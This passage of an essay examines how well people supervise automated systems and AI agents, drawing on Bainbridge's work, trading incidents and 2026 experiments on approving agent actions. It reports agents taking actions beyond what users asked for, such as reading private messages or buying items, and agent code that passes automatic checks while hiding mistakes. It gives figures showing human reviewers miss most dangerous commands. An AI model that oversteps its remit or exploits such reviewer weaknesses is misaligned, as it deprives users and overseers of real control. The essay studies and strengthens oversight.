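Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may be a novice again when it fails. The operator also lacks a feel for what is happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. A security analyst called at 3 a.m. has to start without it.

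Most people also can't watch effectively for a rare fault. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more factors, a supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

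Automation can even hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. An agent that keeps restarting a failing service could do the same. Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument built on earlier studies, and it deals with industrial plants and aircraft rather than networks or markets. But its argument fits the experience of Knight's staff fairly well, since they had to work out what their own system was doing when they most needed to know.

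People also rely too much on machines that are usually right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several studies of this automation bias. In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, people doing flight tasks followed automated advice they wouldn't have come up with themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. In 2019 Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

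People asked to approve an AI system's decision usually see that decision before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with the system when they see things in this order.

Security analysts seem to rely heavily on AI once they have it. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent over a year in a security operations centre, where analysts handle a company's alerts, and built an AI assistant there. In more than 90% of the cases where analysts consulted it, they reused its output in their closing reports. Most of the alerts were routine, so the output may have been good, but analysts could also have reused it this often because they had stopped checking it.

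### Experiments with people supervising AI agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. In a second group, an AI model let through eight actions it considered fine and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants had fewer requests to read, yet they blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

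A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who disliked an action could rule it out with "never", so the requests went mostly to more permissive people, but that can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Some of its members joined in a later round of recruitment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some of the excessive actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so approving one wasn't always a mistake.

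Programmers did no better at finding an agent's hidden mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a mistake. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these mistakes, or 39%. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed one.

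Participants usually noticed a mistake when a check visibly failed, and this briefly made them more careful. They caught half of the hidden mistakes that came in the very next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The lowest catch rate comes from a test run by Anthropic and described by Hyrax, in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate AI model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made automatic review the default in its coding agent in August 2026. Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but this isn't a failure rate because most requests are harmless. Anthropic sells the product,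 so outsiders should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures.

None of these experiments reproduced an emergency, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. The time pressure of a real emergency might make people worse at oversight. But an emergency usually begins with an alarm, and Dissanayake's participants did much better when something had visibly failed. The results are therefore most worrying for mistakes an agent makes during a response that cause no visible failure, such as isolating the wrong server while everyone is watching the compromised one.

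### Blocks that nobody can click away

Fixed blocks are the best supported of the proposed remedies. At Citigroup, the limits that the trader couldn't override cancelled $248 billion of the order, while the warnings he could override stopped nothing. The FCA found that a hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules stopped all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules.

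Someone still has to set the hard limit at the right level. After the incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a hard limit of $4 billion, the level New York already used. That limit is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed one zero too many, the $580 million order would have fallen under the limit and triggered only a warning.

Limits also go out of date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, Citigroup's staff raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the mistaken order two years later. In a breach, a hard block is better suited to preventing the deletion of backups than to limiting the isolation of machines, because any cap on isolation may be too low for fast ransomware.

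### Authority to act before the cause is known

Knight might have contained its losses with a single written instruction for the engineer on duty to disconnect the servers if an account went over its limit and nobody could explain why within five minutes. If the losses grew evenly, Knight would have lost about $50 million instead of $460 million. Disconnecting the servers would have interrupted some customers' orders, but they usually handled only about 1% of trading in US shares, so customers could have traded elsewhere.

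The evidence for this remedy is mixed and comes from individual cases rather than experiments. When thieves robbed Binance in October 2026, its security and wallet teams could already act without executives' approval, according to The Straits Times. The exchange still lost about $6.3 billion, largely because the alarm came late and the teams had no tested way to cancel the attackers' permission. Authority helps only if the person gets the alarm in time and has a switch that works at the first attempt, unlike Citigroup's trader, who had to try several times.

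### Drills

Bainbridge recommended that operators practise on realistic simulators, so that they could use a few well-learned actions to give themselves time to work out the cause. She accepted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she said training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Disconnecting first and diagnosing later is one general strategy.

There is only a little evidence that practice helps people supervise AI agents. Dissanayake's participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone got this feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from it rather than from getting used to the tasks. Participants' confidence hardly changed. The benefit of a yearly drill might fade quickly if a single correct task is really enough to make people less careful.

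Drills can also do damage. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery drill. One of its desks mistakenly kept using the data when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. This is a reason to keep drills separate from live systems, not to stop running them.

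### Fewer approvals

Reserving human approval for a few weighty decisions is worth doing mainly because it saves time, and it won't turn a poor reviewer into a good one. Many people would do it to keep reviewers from getting tired, and tiredness does seem to matter, since the people in Anthropic's test blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. But even at the start they missed about five out of six, and Yan's second group, which had little more than half as many requests as the first, did no better.

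The content of the request may matter more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effect. In 80, the user had told the agent to stop asking. People may look more closely at whole plans than at single steps. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a mistake.

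*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation when it can't. Extra confirmation didn't help at Citigroup, where the trader clicked OK on a figure of $196 billion. The software could have asked the trader to type the intended total before displaying its own, and refused the order if the two didn't match. This would have made the trader form an expectation first, which is what eventually exposed the mistake. None of these experiments tested such a design in an emergency, but it would be easy to try.

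### Why weak approval doesn't justify autonomy

These results support the argument that human approval often adds delay without much safety, but they don't show that an agent is safe without it. Knight lost its money while its servers were acting without approval. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and a reviewer catches 14% of the harmful ones, as in Anthropic's test. If only one action is harmful, the reviewer will probably miss it, and approval will have achieved very little. If 200 are harmful, the reviewer stops 28 and lets 172 through, and a company shouldn't use that agent with or without approval. The case for autonomy has to rest on the agent's own error rate and the size of its mistakes, not on people's weakness as reviewers.

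*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys research and concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. If a tired person is replaced, a separate automatic reviewer like the one Anthropic tested is better than no reviewer, but Anthropic's would still have let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

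Autonomy also deprives people of the practice they need to take over when the agent fails. Suppose a security team handles 200 incidents a year, and an agent takes over all but the hardest 2%. That leaves four for the team's eight analysts, so each gets one about every two years. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. A company that buys an agent to save on staff is unlikely to plan for that training.

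Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, a security team could send every tenth minor alert to an analyst without the agent's assessment. The delay would do little harm if the team chose alerts where losses grow slowly, and comparing the analyst's assessment with the agent's would help measure how often each is wrong. Traders can't practise on a real crash, so they depend more on simulations.

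Supporters of human-led response have to do more than put a person in charge. In the broad version, AI recommends and a person decides, but this could become AI-led in practice if analysts accept nearly every recommendation. Analysts should therefore record their own view before they see the recommendation, at least for serious steps. The strict version avoids this problem because AI gives no advice during the emergency, but people then have to cope with the raw alerts, which Citigroup's covering desk failed to do. In either version, people can't be the only defence against something as fast as Knight's servers. Bainbridge thought failures that happen within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that the plant should not be built if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

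These results favour limits set in advance over either alternative, because people choose the limits when they have time to think, and the software enforces them even when everyone is distracted. But a company that answers "ask" to most questions, as Yan's participants did, still relies on human approval. It has to decide which actions the machine may always take and which it may never take, and review those decisions regularly.

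The company also has to plan for when the agent reaches a limit and calls someone. That person may need 15 minutes to understand the situation, as long as the operators Bainbridge described took to understand their plant. In a breach, the agent can often give them that time by keeping the affected machines isolated. In a market, a five-minute pause in trading a stock gives people only a third of that time.
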